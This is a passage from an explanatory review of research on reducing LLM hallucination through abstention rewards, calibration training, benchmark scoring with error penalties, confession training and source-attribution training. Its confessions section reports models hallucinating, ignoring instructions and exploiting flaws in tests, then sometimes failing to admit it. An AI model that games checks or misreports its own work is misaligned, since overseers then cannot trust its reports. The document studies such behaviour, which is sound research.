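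Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the prompt to reflect. When the researchers asked the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with the same reward on maths problems. On 100 very hard ones, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 after training on right-or-wrong rewards and 0.71 for GPT-5, which was only prompted to state its confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, although this training used only maths problems. The researchers call calibration a skill independent of factual knowledge.

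The SimpleQA result supports a weaker claim, that the model became better at ranking its answers by reliability. It got only 5.8% of the questions right, and its stated confidence was still off by about 46 percentage points on average, down from 82, so a user who took its percentages literally would have been badly misled. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.84 on the same questions.

The researchers also adapted the method to long solutions, where one doubtful step can spoil the result. The model states its confidence in each step, and training treats the lowest figure as its confidence in the whole solution. The model can avoid a penalty for a wrong result by giving a low figure to just one step, and the weakest step is the natural choice. Training this way raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79, although the training data labeled only the final result as right or wrong.

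Later methods extend the same idea. *RL-ARC* adds the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, and *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after it reasons. After training on maths, *CALIBER* improved calibration on science and trivia questions but did not eliminate calibration error on them.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared models trained separately for specific error penalties with an RLCR-style model whose answers they filtered by stated confidence. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the separately trained models scored higher when the penalty was high, so stated confidence isn't always the best basis for abstaining. A hospital that knows how harmful a wrong answer would be might prefer a model trained for that penalty, but a confidence figure is more useful in a general assistant, whose users have different needs.

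### A comparison with filters

Terven and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning improves on methods that need less computation. Using Qwen3 14B, they compared four versions of three-valued training with the two outside filters described earlier. They ran each training method three times. A correct answer scored 1 minus the threshold and a wrong one scored minus the threshold, so at 85% the scores were 0.15 and −0.85. The table gives averages for new TriviaQA questions at thresholds of 65% and 85%.

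| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model with the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, same penalty at every threshold | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty tied to the threshold (best version) | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Filter using the original model's confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
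| Filter using a trained copy of the model | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| Abstaining on everything | 0% | n/a | 0 |

All four versions of reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious than the prompt alone did, but none scored as high as either filter. Differences between the versions varied widely between runs. Tying the penalty to the threshold raised the score by 0.075 in one run and lowered it by 0.019 in another. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by only about 2 percentage points, and did so even in the version whose penalty never changed. On NQ-Open, the reinforcement learning versions and the trained filter scored worse than abstaining on every question would have.

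This doesn't rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning, because each run used only 504 questions and the automatic grader required an exact match with a list of accepted answers. A reviewer checked 150 replies and judged 40 correct that the grader had marked wrong, so training probably penalised some right answers. In an earlier experiment, the same model scored 0.167 higher on TriviaQA when trained with a three-valued reward than with a right-or-wrong reward. The evidence that penalties are better than no penalties is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are better than a good filter, which also took fewer resources to train.

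### Paying for an honest report afterwards

Any reward for the answer itself conflicts with rewarding honesty, because a confident wrong answer that fools the grader still earns full marks. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described a way to avoid this conflict in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After answering, the model is asked for a "confession", a report on how well the answer followed its instructions and where the model was unsure. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that has invented a fact or cheated on a coding test can therefore admit it without losing the points it gained.

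The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination, ignoring instructions and exploiting flaws in a test. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. A model that rarely misbehaved could also achieve a low figure, even if it seldom confessed. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, as the model often confessed without it.

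The method assumes that admitting a fault is easier for the model than inventing a cover story that would satisfy the grader. The researchers found some support for this, especially where the misbehaviour was blatant. But a confession does not correct the false answer, so it helps only if a user reads it or a program acts on it. The model can also confess only the faults it can detect, so an honest confession will omit a falsehood that the model has learned as fact.

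## How tests reward guessing, and how current models score when wrong answers cost points

Training a model to abstain achieves little if developers then prefer models that guess, and Kalai and colleagues argue that they do. Developers compare models mainly by accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and on that measure "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, as it does in reinforcement learning that doesn't penalize errors.

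Developers also use test scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods. Suppose a new method cuts a model's wrong answers from 30% to 10% and its right answers from 60% to 57%. Most users would probably prefer the new model, but a developer looking only at accuracy would see a three-point loss and might drop the method.

### What popular tests reward

In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, have no "I don't know" option. In SWE-bench, where models fix software bugs, admitting uncertainty scores the same as a failed fix.

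The exception was WildBench, in which language models mark replies to real users out of ten. The marking guide gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A partly invented answer can therefore score higher than an honest "I don't know".

Some tests reward abstention. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, has questions about social bias for which "I don't know" is the correct answer, but they aren't on its main leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues doubt that more tests of this kind would help while the most prominent tests still reward guessing.

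Two OpenAI models illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 obscure factual questions. Each model answered the questions twice, once with no mention of scoring and once with an instruction never to abstain.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56 |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −5 |
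| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −55 |

When given only the question, o4-mini is more accurate, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower score in the first test came from its caution. That caution was justified, because the instruction to guess led GPT-5-mini to answer about another 62% of the questions, and it got only about one in eleven of those right, compared with 43% of the questions it answered without that instruction.

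OpenAI released GPT-5-mini anyway, so accuracy on SimpleQA can't be the only factor in which models reach the public. Kalai and colleagues show that popular tests reward guessing, and note that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of them. They don't document a developer rejecting a more honest model because of its accuracy. Their claim about how developers choose models is plausible, especially as three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, but the paper supports it only indirectly.

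### Questions that state the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" questions, which include the scoring rule. In one version, the prompt tells the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%, and adds that an abstention will count as 75% correct.

This scoring rule is equivalent to the error penalty from reinforcement learning. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so a wrong answer loses 3 points. This rescaling doesn't change which choice is best.

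One reason to state the penalty is that no single penalty suits every question. A wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without assigning penalties. An open rubric lets researchers test the same model at several penalties.

Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt also removes the disadvantage that GPT-5-mini had. When errors carry no penalty, the prompt tells the model to make its best guess, so a model that is cautious by default can guess without losing accuracy. Kalai and colleagues therefore want open-rubric versions of existing benchmarks, so that the scores developers already publish would stop favouring models that always guess.

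They acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when asking a question, so a model could do well on open rubrics and still misjudge how cautious to be in an ordinary conversation.

### An experiment with four commercial models

In February 2026 the researchers tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer, and if not, "I don't know". Like semantic entropy, the method relies on invented answers tending to vary.

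The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the questions again came from SimpleQA. The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
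| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for the first three models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out.

The researchers then repeated the test with the rubric in the prompt, at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. These are the scores per 100 questions at the two lower penalties:

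| Model | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0, with the check | Penalty 1 | Penalty 1, with the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

The check now helped every model at every penalty. When the penalty was zero, abstaining had no benefit, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of comparing them for consistency. A developer could use the same method to raise accuracy on an ordinary test. The experiment therefore shows that one system can do well at every penalty if it knows the penalty, but not whether developers would build one.

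At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, although its instructions were to answer only if it was at least 75% sure. At a penalty of 9, it means more than a tenth were wrong. In all but one case, the models abstained more when the threshold rose, but not enough.

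The researchers used each model's default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the table does not reliably show which of the four models is best.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

To follow a stated threshold, a model has to recognise that it may abstain, estimate its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon tested these abilities separately in 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that offered "I abstain" as a reply changed their behaviour far more than the threshold did. With that line in the prompt, the models already abstained 93% of the time at the 50% threshold, so the rate had little room to rise at higher thresholds.

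Without the line, the models had plenty of room to abstain more as the threshold rose, but raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question.

Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 90%, as long as the change in threshold doesn't affect its confidence in its answer. On average, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions, and one version broke it on 40%.

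Poor self-knowledge could explain badly chosen abstentions. To rule this out, Moon showed the model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. At a stated probability of 80%, the model should give the answer if the threshold is 50% and withhold it if the threshold is 90%. The models mostly failed to apply the threshold even when given this probability. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, the average was 0.037. It rose to 0.18 when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of a real one.

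Some larger models did better on this exercise. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4, also with 14 billion weights, scored 0.31, though on only 20 questions. Their higher scores hardly affected how they behaved when they had to judge their own answers. When they could answer "I abstain", raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by about 3 percentage points. OLMo 2 32B responded even less to the threshold, although it was one model that scored better at 75% than it would have by abstaining on every question.

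Moon worked alone and tested open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models. The four in the SimpleQA experiment clearly responded to the threshold. But other research Moon cites found that large models also depart from stated thresholds. GPT-4o, for instance, abstained on 47% of questions when it should have answered anything it was at least 10% sure of.

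*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini under extreme scoring rules. The prompt announced the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and the model chose whether to answer. If it abstained, the researchers then made it guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. The questions came from PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects. The second column gives the confidence above which answering would score better on average than abstaining.

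| Points for right / wrong / abstaining | Answering pays above | Wrong, of those answered | Right answers not withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 94.2% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 90.6% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | Never | 28.5% | 67.7% |

Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 had practically no effect, although it should have made the model answer only when it was almost certain. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points made the model more cautious, but it still gave about two thirds of the right answers it could have given, though each earned 39 points less than an abstention.

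This seems to conflict with Moon's results. The threshold in Moon's prompts was the reward for abstaining, and changing it did little. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. That fits most of the evidence, although the jump from 0.4 to 40 points clearly had some effect.

Prompts can still make a model more selective about which questions it answers. The full I-CALM prompt asks for a confidence figure, states payoffs of 1, −1 and 0.4, and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the PopQA questions and got 36% of those wrong. When asked only to answer the question, it answered 97% and got 53% of those wrong. Removing the principles from the full prompt raised the error rate among its answers to 42%. Removing the request for a confidence figure reduced the share of questions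 it answered to 25%, and it withheld many right answers.

Zong and colleagues compared this, at the same coverage, with a program that shows only the answers with the highest stated confidence. For GPT-5 mini, the program did slightly better, with 32% of the answers wrong. The prompt did better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by less than a point, and for Llama 3 8B, where it reduced the error rate from 57% to 52%.

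A program adjusts coverage to the threshold more reliably. In Moon's tests, a filter based on each model's judgement of its own answers let through 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Like other filters, it depended on suitable calibration questions. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, it scored worse at the 75% threshold than abstaining on every question would have.

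Open rubrics still work as a test despite these failures, because a model that ignores the penalty will lose points. But the failures are a reason not to treat a high abstention rate as evidence that a model takes the penalty into account. Moon recommends also reporting whether a model's decisions change with the threshold and which questions it chooses to answer.

### The design of AA-Omniscience

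AA-Omniscience gives a longer record of how commercial models behave when wrong answers lose points. Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025. Its 6,000 questions covered 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it revised a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to ask which Privy Council case did so in 2020.

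The models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt instructs them to be clear if they don't know the answer, because this is better than getting it wrong. It doesn't state the size of the penalty, so the rubric is only partly open. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. As before, the hallucination rate is a share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions.

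Jackson and colleagues selected questions that were difficult for leading models, so the results don't show how often a model is wrong in everyday use. They also acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may favor related OpenAI models, that all the questions are in English, and that many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

### A year of results

The table shows some of the models that led on at least one measure. Figures marked "about" or "at most" are calculated from the other published figures.

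| Date | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 5 |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | about 17 |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | about 50% | about 33 |
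| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | about 20 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | about 73% | 43 |
| November 2026, new questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 |
| November 2026, new questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | 54 |
| November 2026, new questions | Gemini 4 Argon | at most 49% | 4% | at most 46 |

At launch, only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first overall because it guessed less often than Grok 4 and GPT-5, which answered more questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate in Jackson and colleagues' announcement, but it answered so few questions correctly that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones. Larger open models tended to be more accurate, but they did not consistently guess less.

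Gemini 3 Pro then took first place because it answered more questions correctly, though it still guessed almost every time it lacked an answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives its hallucination rate as 88%, the same as for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a similar gain on its own FACTS benchmark, where Gemini 3 Pro's error rate on questions answered from memory was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A model can therefore make fewer errors without getting better at declining questions it can't answer.

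Gemini 3.1 Pro changed in the opposite way. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that its hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3's. Accuracy fell only from 56% to 55% in Jackson and colleagues' figures from March 2026. That amounts to about 16 fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer per 100 questions. The improvement must have come mostly from guessing less, since the model answered no more questions correctly than before.

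Other developers didn't necessarily follow. When Jackson and colleagues updated the results in April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It answered about 37 questions in 100 incorrectly.

The hallucination rate alone can be misleading. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only a billion weights. A model that small can store few of the facts the test covers, but it can get a rate near zero by declining to answer almost every question it doesn't know. It still had the lowest rate in September, when Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first on net score with 44, a point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

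In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable, so Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over September's best score does not measure progress.

In the November table, Carbon has the top net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Its accuracy follows from these two figures. If $a$ is the share of questions it answers correctly, then

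$$a - 0.11\,(1-a) = 0.54, \qquad \text{so} \quad a \approx 0.59$$

Carbon therefore gives about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, while Claude Fable 5.1 gives 68 and 22. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is better if it does more.

Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate of 4% is lower than Carbon's, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. Argon is more cautious than Carbon but less accurate. It isn't among the top three on net score, so it answers at most about 49% of the questions correctly.

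### Better training or tuning to the test

The fall from 88% to 4% in a year could mean that Google taught its models to recognise when they don't know an answer, or that it tuned them to this kind of test. Developers had a growing incentive to do well on AA-Omniscience. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added the test to its main index of model intelligence and dropped three others, including MMLU-Pro. Wrong answers then lowered a headline score, much as Kalai and colleagues had recommended.

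The crudest way to tune a model to the test would be to train it on the answers. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions and kept the rest private, so a model that had memorised the public ones should do better on them. Across 86 models, it found that scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. This is good evidence against widespread memorisation, though an individual model could still have memorised answers.

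Models may also have learned to abstain when a prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Every AA-Omniscience prompt includes such an instruction, but few users would think to add one. The wording of a prompt can matter a lot, since in Moon's experiments a request for a short reply was enough to undo abstention that a model had learned. Google's low rates are therefore weaker evidence of how its models behave without this instruction than of how they behave with it.

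*Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's blog review of the model and safety cards for Google's Argon, reports that the training data and methods are of the usual types and that hallucinations are down, though the card still lists them as a general limitation of such models. That description doesn't identify what lowered the rate. Thezvi also complains that Google sometimes switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead.

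Anthropic and OpenAI both measure the trade-off between making errors and abstaining. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as the source of the net score they discuss, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5 as evidence that GPT-5-mini avoids errors by abstaining. However, it is impossible to tell from a score which training method produced it.

Developers' own hallucination rates also can't be compared without knowing how each developer defines hallucination. Sims reports in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that Gemini 3 hallucinated 28% of the time without web search in Google's internal tests. Gemini 3 Pro also got 28% of SimpleQA wrong in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, but it abstained on about 1% of the questions, so its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis' definition would have been about 97%.

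## Training a model to know where its knowledge came from

Even a model that abstains when it should gives its other answers without any way to check them. A stated confidence of 90% helps a reader decide whether to rely on a birthday, but the reader needs a source to check the date. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to name sources reliably from memory.

### The case that training ignores sources

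Suppose a medical textbook and an anonymous forum post give different doses for the same drug. Pretraining shifts the weights a little towards each dose. The loss doesn't depend on whether the model can later name the source of either dose, so training doesn't reward the model for preserving that link. Training also doesn't record that one source deserves more trust than the other.

When a user asks a model for the source of a dose it has given, the model writes the author, title and year that seem most probable given the claim. This reference is also a guess, but it looks certain because there is no standard way to express doubt in a reference.

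In *Rethinking Search* (2021), Metzler and colleagues complained that language models can't justify what they write by pointing to supporting documents in their training text. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues write that models don't cite reliably because standard pretraining neglects attribution.

Both papers are about attribution. Source authentication would also require a model to establish that the document exists, supports the claim and is credible, so saying that developers have not trained models for it is a bigger claim.

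Pretraining text contains more information about its origin than the argument suggests. Web pages have titles and bylines, and scientific papers have bibliographies. Models learn some of this information, and they are noticeably better at naming Wikipedia articles than other documents. Developers have also used it deliberately in at least one earlier model. Khalifa and colleagues describe Galactica, a science model from 2022, as trained to predict citations from the references in scientific articles. This training covered only scientific articles, while most pretraining text comes from elsewhere.

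### Not done, or not disclosed

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that commercial AI services don't disclose their training data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer labels that data by source or trains its models to use the labels. Several smaller projects publish all their training text, so anyone can check those. For the leading commercial models, the evidence shows only that developers haven't publicly described such training.

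Wührl and colleagues also raise the problem of deciding which claims need a source, which any training method would have to solve. A quotation from a politician clearly needs one and "grass is green" does not, but many claims fall somewhere in between.

### Attaching identifiers to documents

Khalifa and colleagues tried to build the missing link between claims and documents. They made up 100,000 short documents, each mixing facts about two to four fictitious people, and gave every document an identifier. One document states that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams, along with facts about three other people. Its identifier is "bro-goo-aus-joh", from the first letters of the four surnames. The training and test had three steps:

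1. Continue pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on the documents with their identifiers inserted.
2. Fine-tune it on questions about half of the documents, with each target answer followed by the identifier of the document that supports it.
3. Ask it about the other half, whose identifiers it has met only in pretraining.

The third step is the real test, because no developer could write questions about every document in a pretraining corpus.

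The position of the identifier mattered a great deal. When it appeared only at the end of the document, the model learned to produce it after reading the whole text. A question supplies only one fact, which usually wasn't enough for the model to find the identifier. Putting it at the beginning failed too. Putting it after every sentence worked, because the identifier then directly followed every fact. But this made the training text about 80% longer and left the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.

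One compromise was to put the identifier once at the end of each document and train the model to follow its answer with the rest of the document, then the identifier. This damaged the model's prose less, but made every cited answer longer and slower to produce.

With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions about the held-out documents correctly. Its first choice of identifier was also right for 47.3% of those correct answers. It therefore gave both the right answer and the right source for about 42% of all the questions.

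The surnames in the identifiers might have made the right one too easy to pick, since a question about Lora Johnston hints at "joh". With random eight-digit numbers instead, the model still picked the right identifier for 39.8% of its correct answers, so most of its success did not depend on the hint.

The set-up helped the model in other ways. Each fact appeared in exactly one document, so there was always a single right citation. The model also saw several versions of each document with the sentences in a different order, and it couldn't cite well without them. Repeating the facts in other documents improved its answers but not its citations. Finally, the software let the model write only identifiers that existed. The model could still choose the wrong document, but the software, rather than anything the model had learned, prevented it from inventing one.

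### From fictitious biographies to real documents

*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on real text. The corpus had about 390 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia, other web pages and scientific papers, plus some invented documents that the models could not have seen before. Each document's identifier was its title, which models memorised much better than a number.

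Adding each title to the end of its document, which the researchers call passive indexing, helped very little. Repeating the title after each fact, which had worked on biographies, was hardly better. Each fact in the biographies was a single formulaic sentence, and the question was nearly the same sentence rearranged. Questions about real documents often need information that is spread over several paragraphs or phrased differently, and the model had never been trained to connect a paraphrase with a title.

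"Active indexing" provides that practice. Other language models write extra training text of two kinds:

- **From source to fact.** The question names a document and asks about something in it, and the answer gives the details.
- **From fact to source.** A model receives passages from two to four related documents. It writes a question that requires more than one of them, and an answer with a title after each claim.

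After this stage, the researchers fine-tune the model on questions with cited answers. The table gives citation precision, then citation recall. For the Wikipedia and web questions, precision is the share of citations that support their claim, and recall is the share of claims that the citations fully support. For the other two question sets, a citation counts only if it names the document that the question came from.

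| Model and training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning only | 20.0% / 21.2% | 5.9% / 6.4% | 0.6% / 0.8% | 0.9% / 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, passive indexing | 24.1% / 24.2% | 8.9% / 9.0% | 2.4% / 2.4% | 2.4% / 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, active indexing | 30.9% / 31.1% | 29.3% / 29.5% | 32.6% / 33.6% | 24.4% / 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, active indexing | 40.9% / 41.3% | 33.2% / 33.6% | 34.8% / 35.1% | 30.8% / 31.5% |
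| GPT-4.1, prompted with examples | 23.0% / 24.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | not tested |

On scientific papers, active indexing raised the 7B model's citation precision from 2.4% to 32.6%, which is strong evidence that the ability depends on training. But about two thirds of the model's citations were still wrong, so no one could rely on them. In one case, the model explained well why online communities decline as they grow, but cited a document about the far right in Canada three times.

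GPT-4.1 answered the questions far better than the Qwen models but did no better at citing. The test put it at a disadvantage, so its zeros don't prove that OpenAI never trained it to know its sources. Where web pages had poor titles or none, the researchers had a language model write new ones, which GPT-4.1 couldn't have known. Its zero on scientific papers is stronger evidence, since those titles are real. Even there, GPT-4.1 got no credit for citing a different paper that contained the same fact, and it had to write the titles itself while the Qwen models chose from a list.

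### Memorising a title and using it

A model can learn which title belongs to which document and still fail to use this when it answers a question. Huang and colleagues trained 7B models on the invented documents alone. They then gave each model a whole document and asked for its title. Separately, they gave it a question with its own answer and asked which document the answer came from.

| Training | Right title from the whole document | Right title from question and answer |
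| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive indexing | 27.0% | 7.8% |
| Passive indexing, with more repetition | 74.6% | 6.0% |
| Active indexing | 95.2% | 54.2% |

Repetition nearly tripled the first score but slightly lowered the second, so a developer couldn't expect to get good citations just by running ordinary pretraining longer on text with titles attached.

To check whether the model was just choosing the title that sounded most like the answer, the researchers also ranked all 6,822 titles by similarity to the question and answer. On average, the right title came 208th. When many other titles were more similar than the right one, about 40% of the model's citations were still correct, compared with 56% when the right title was easy to guess. The model therefore used the wording of titles when this helped, but had also learned real links between facts and documents.

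One of the published training samples shows a risk in letting language models write the practice material. It cites a document about the film director Jack Arnold for the claim that the series *Alias Smith and Jones* aired in the 1950s, but the series began in 1971. A model trained on this sample practises citing a source for a false statement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinations in the synthetic text could subtly degrade the model, and suggest better filtering.

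### Cost and scale

Active indexing added 2.75 billion tokens to a corpus of 390 million, or about seven new tokens for each original one. The longest training run for the 7B model took 320 hours of computing on H200 graphics processors, compared with 43 for passive indexing. That is manageable for one small corpus. At the same ratio, a corpus of a trillion tokens would need seven trillion tokens of synthetic questions and answers, and commercial pretraining often uses many trillions of tokens.

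On the invented documents, citations were still improving when the synthetic text reached 16 times the size of the original, so adding more might help further. Larger models also generally cited better than smaller ones. But the largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and Huang and colleagues say it's unclear whether the gains would continue, level off or reverse in a model with 100 billion. Neither *Cite Pretrain* nor the work with biographies shows that the method works at the scale of a leading commercial model. A developer may have tried it privately, but there is no public evidence either way.

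Continued pretraining on the invented documents alone also made the 7B model much worse at predicting Wikipedia text and lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 56.0% to 50.5%. Most of this decline came from training on such a narrow set of documents, since accuracy fell to 50.8% even without titles. A model trained to connect its answers with documents may also be more likely to reveal private text it has memorised.

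Khalifa and colleagues suggest a cheaper version in which developers attach identifiers only to sources they consider reliable, such as Wikipedia. People would then have vetted everything the model could cite, but the model would have to report that it had no source for the many things it learned elsewhere.

Once a model has been trained to cite from memory, doing so takes almost no extra computation per answer, while the usual method of citing retrieved documents requires about 130 times as much input text. Retrieval is more accurate when the search works well, though, so citing from memory is most useful as a fallback.

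### Telling memory from the prompt

Even without special training, models carry some information about a simpler distinction, between what they remember and what they have just read. The distinction matters when a company gives a chatbot its policies to work from. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Boer, Brink and Ulmer, 2026) cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. A warning that an answer came from the model's memory rather than the policy documents would have given someone a reason to check it.

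Boer and colleagues built a probe to detect from a model's activations whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the text it was given. They picked out names of people, places and organisations from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and tested whether the model could supply each name without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage and had the model complete a sentence that called for it, so the answer had to come from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the answer had to come from the text. They then trained the probe on these examples.

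On three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the best probes scored between 0.95 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the words of the passages scored about 0.67, so differences in wording explain only part of the result.

The probe was also between 94% and nearly 100% accurate on two outside sets of questions, but it could have achieved this just by detecting whether a question came with a passage, since every question in one set did and none in the other did. The researchers therefore added an irrelevant paragraph to questions that the models could answer from memory. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory, though the score fell to 0.72 when the irrelevant paragraph happened to contain the right answer word for word.

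Using the wrong source made mistakes more likely. Error rates rose by up to about 70% when a model needed its memory but relied on a misleading passage, and by about 30% when it needed the passage but relied on memory. Many answers were wrong even when the model used the right source.

The probe's main limitation for the argument about pretraining is that it treats memory as a single source. It can indicate that a drug dose came from the weights, but not whether the model learned it from the textbook or the forum post. Each model also needs its own probe, and an outside program has to read the signal because the model doesn't report it.

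### Whether models can report who said what

A model's statements about where information came from can be much less accurate than the signals inside it. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, borrowed a psychology test of "reality monitoring", the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. In some trials, the user gave the model a pair of words and the model repeated the second. In others, the user gave one word and the model made up its partner. The model then had to say whether the second word had come from the user or from itself.

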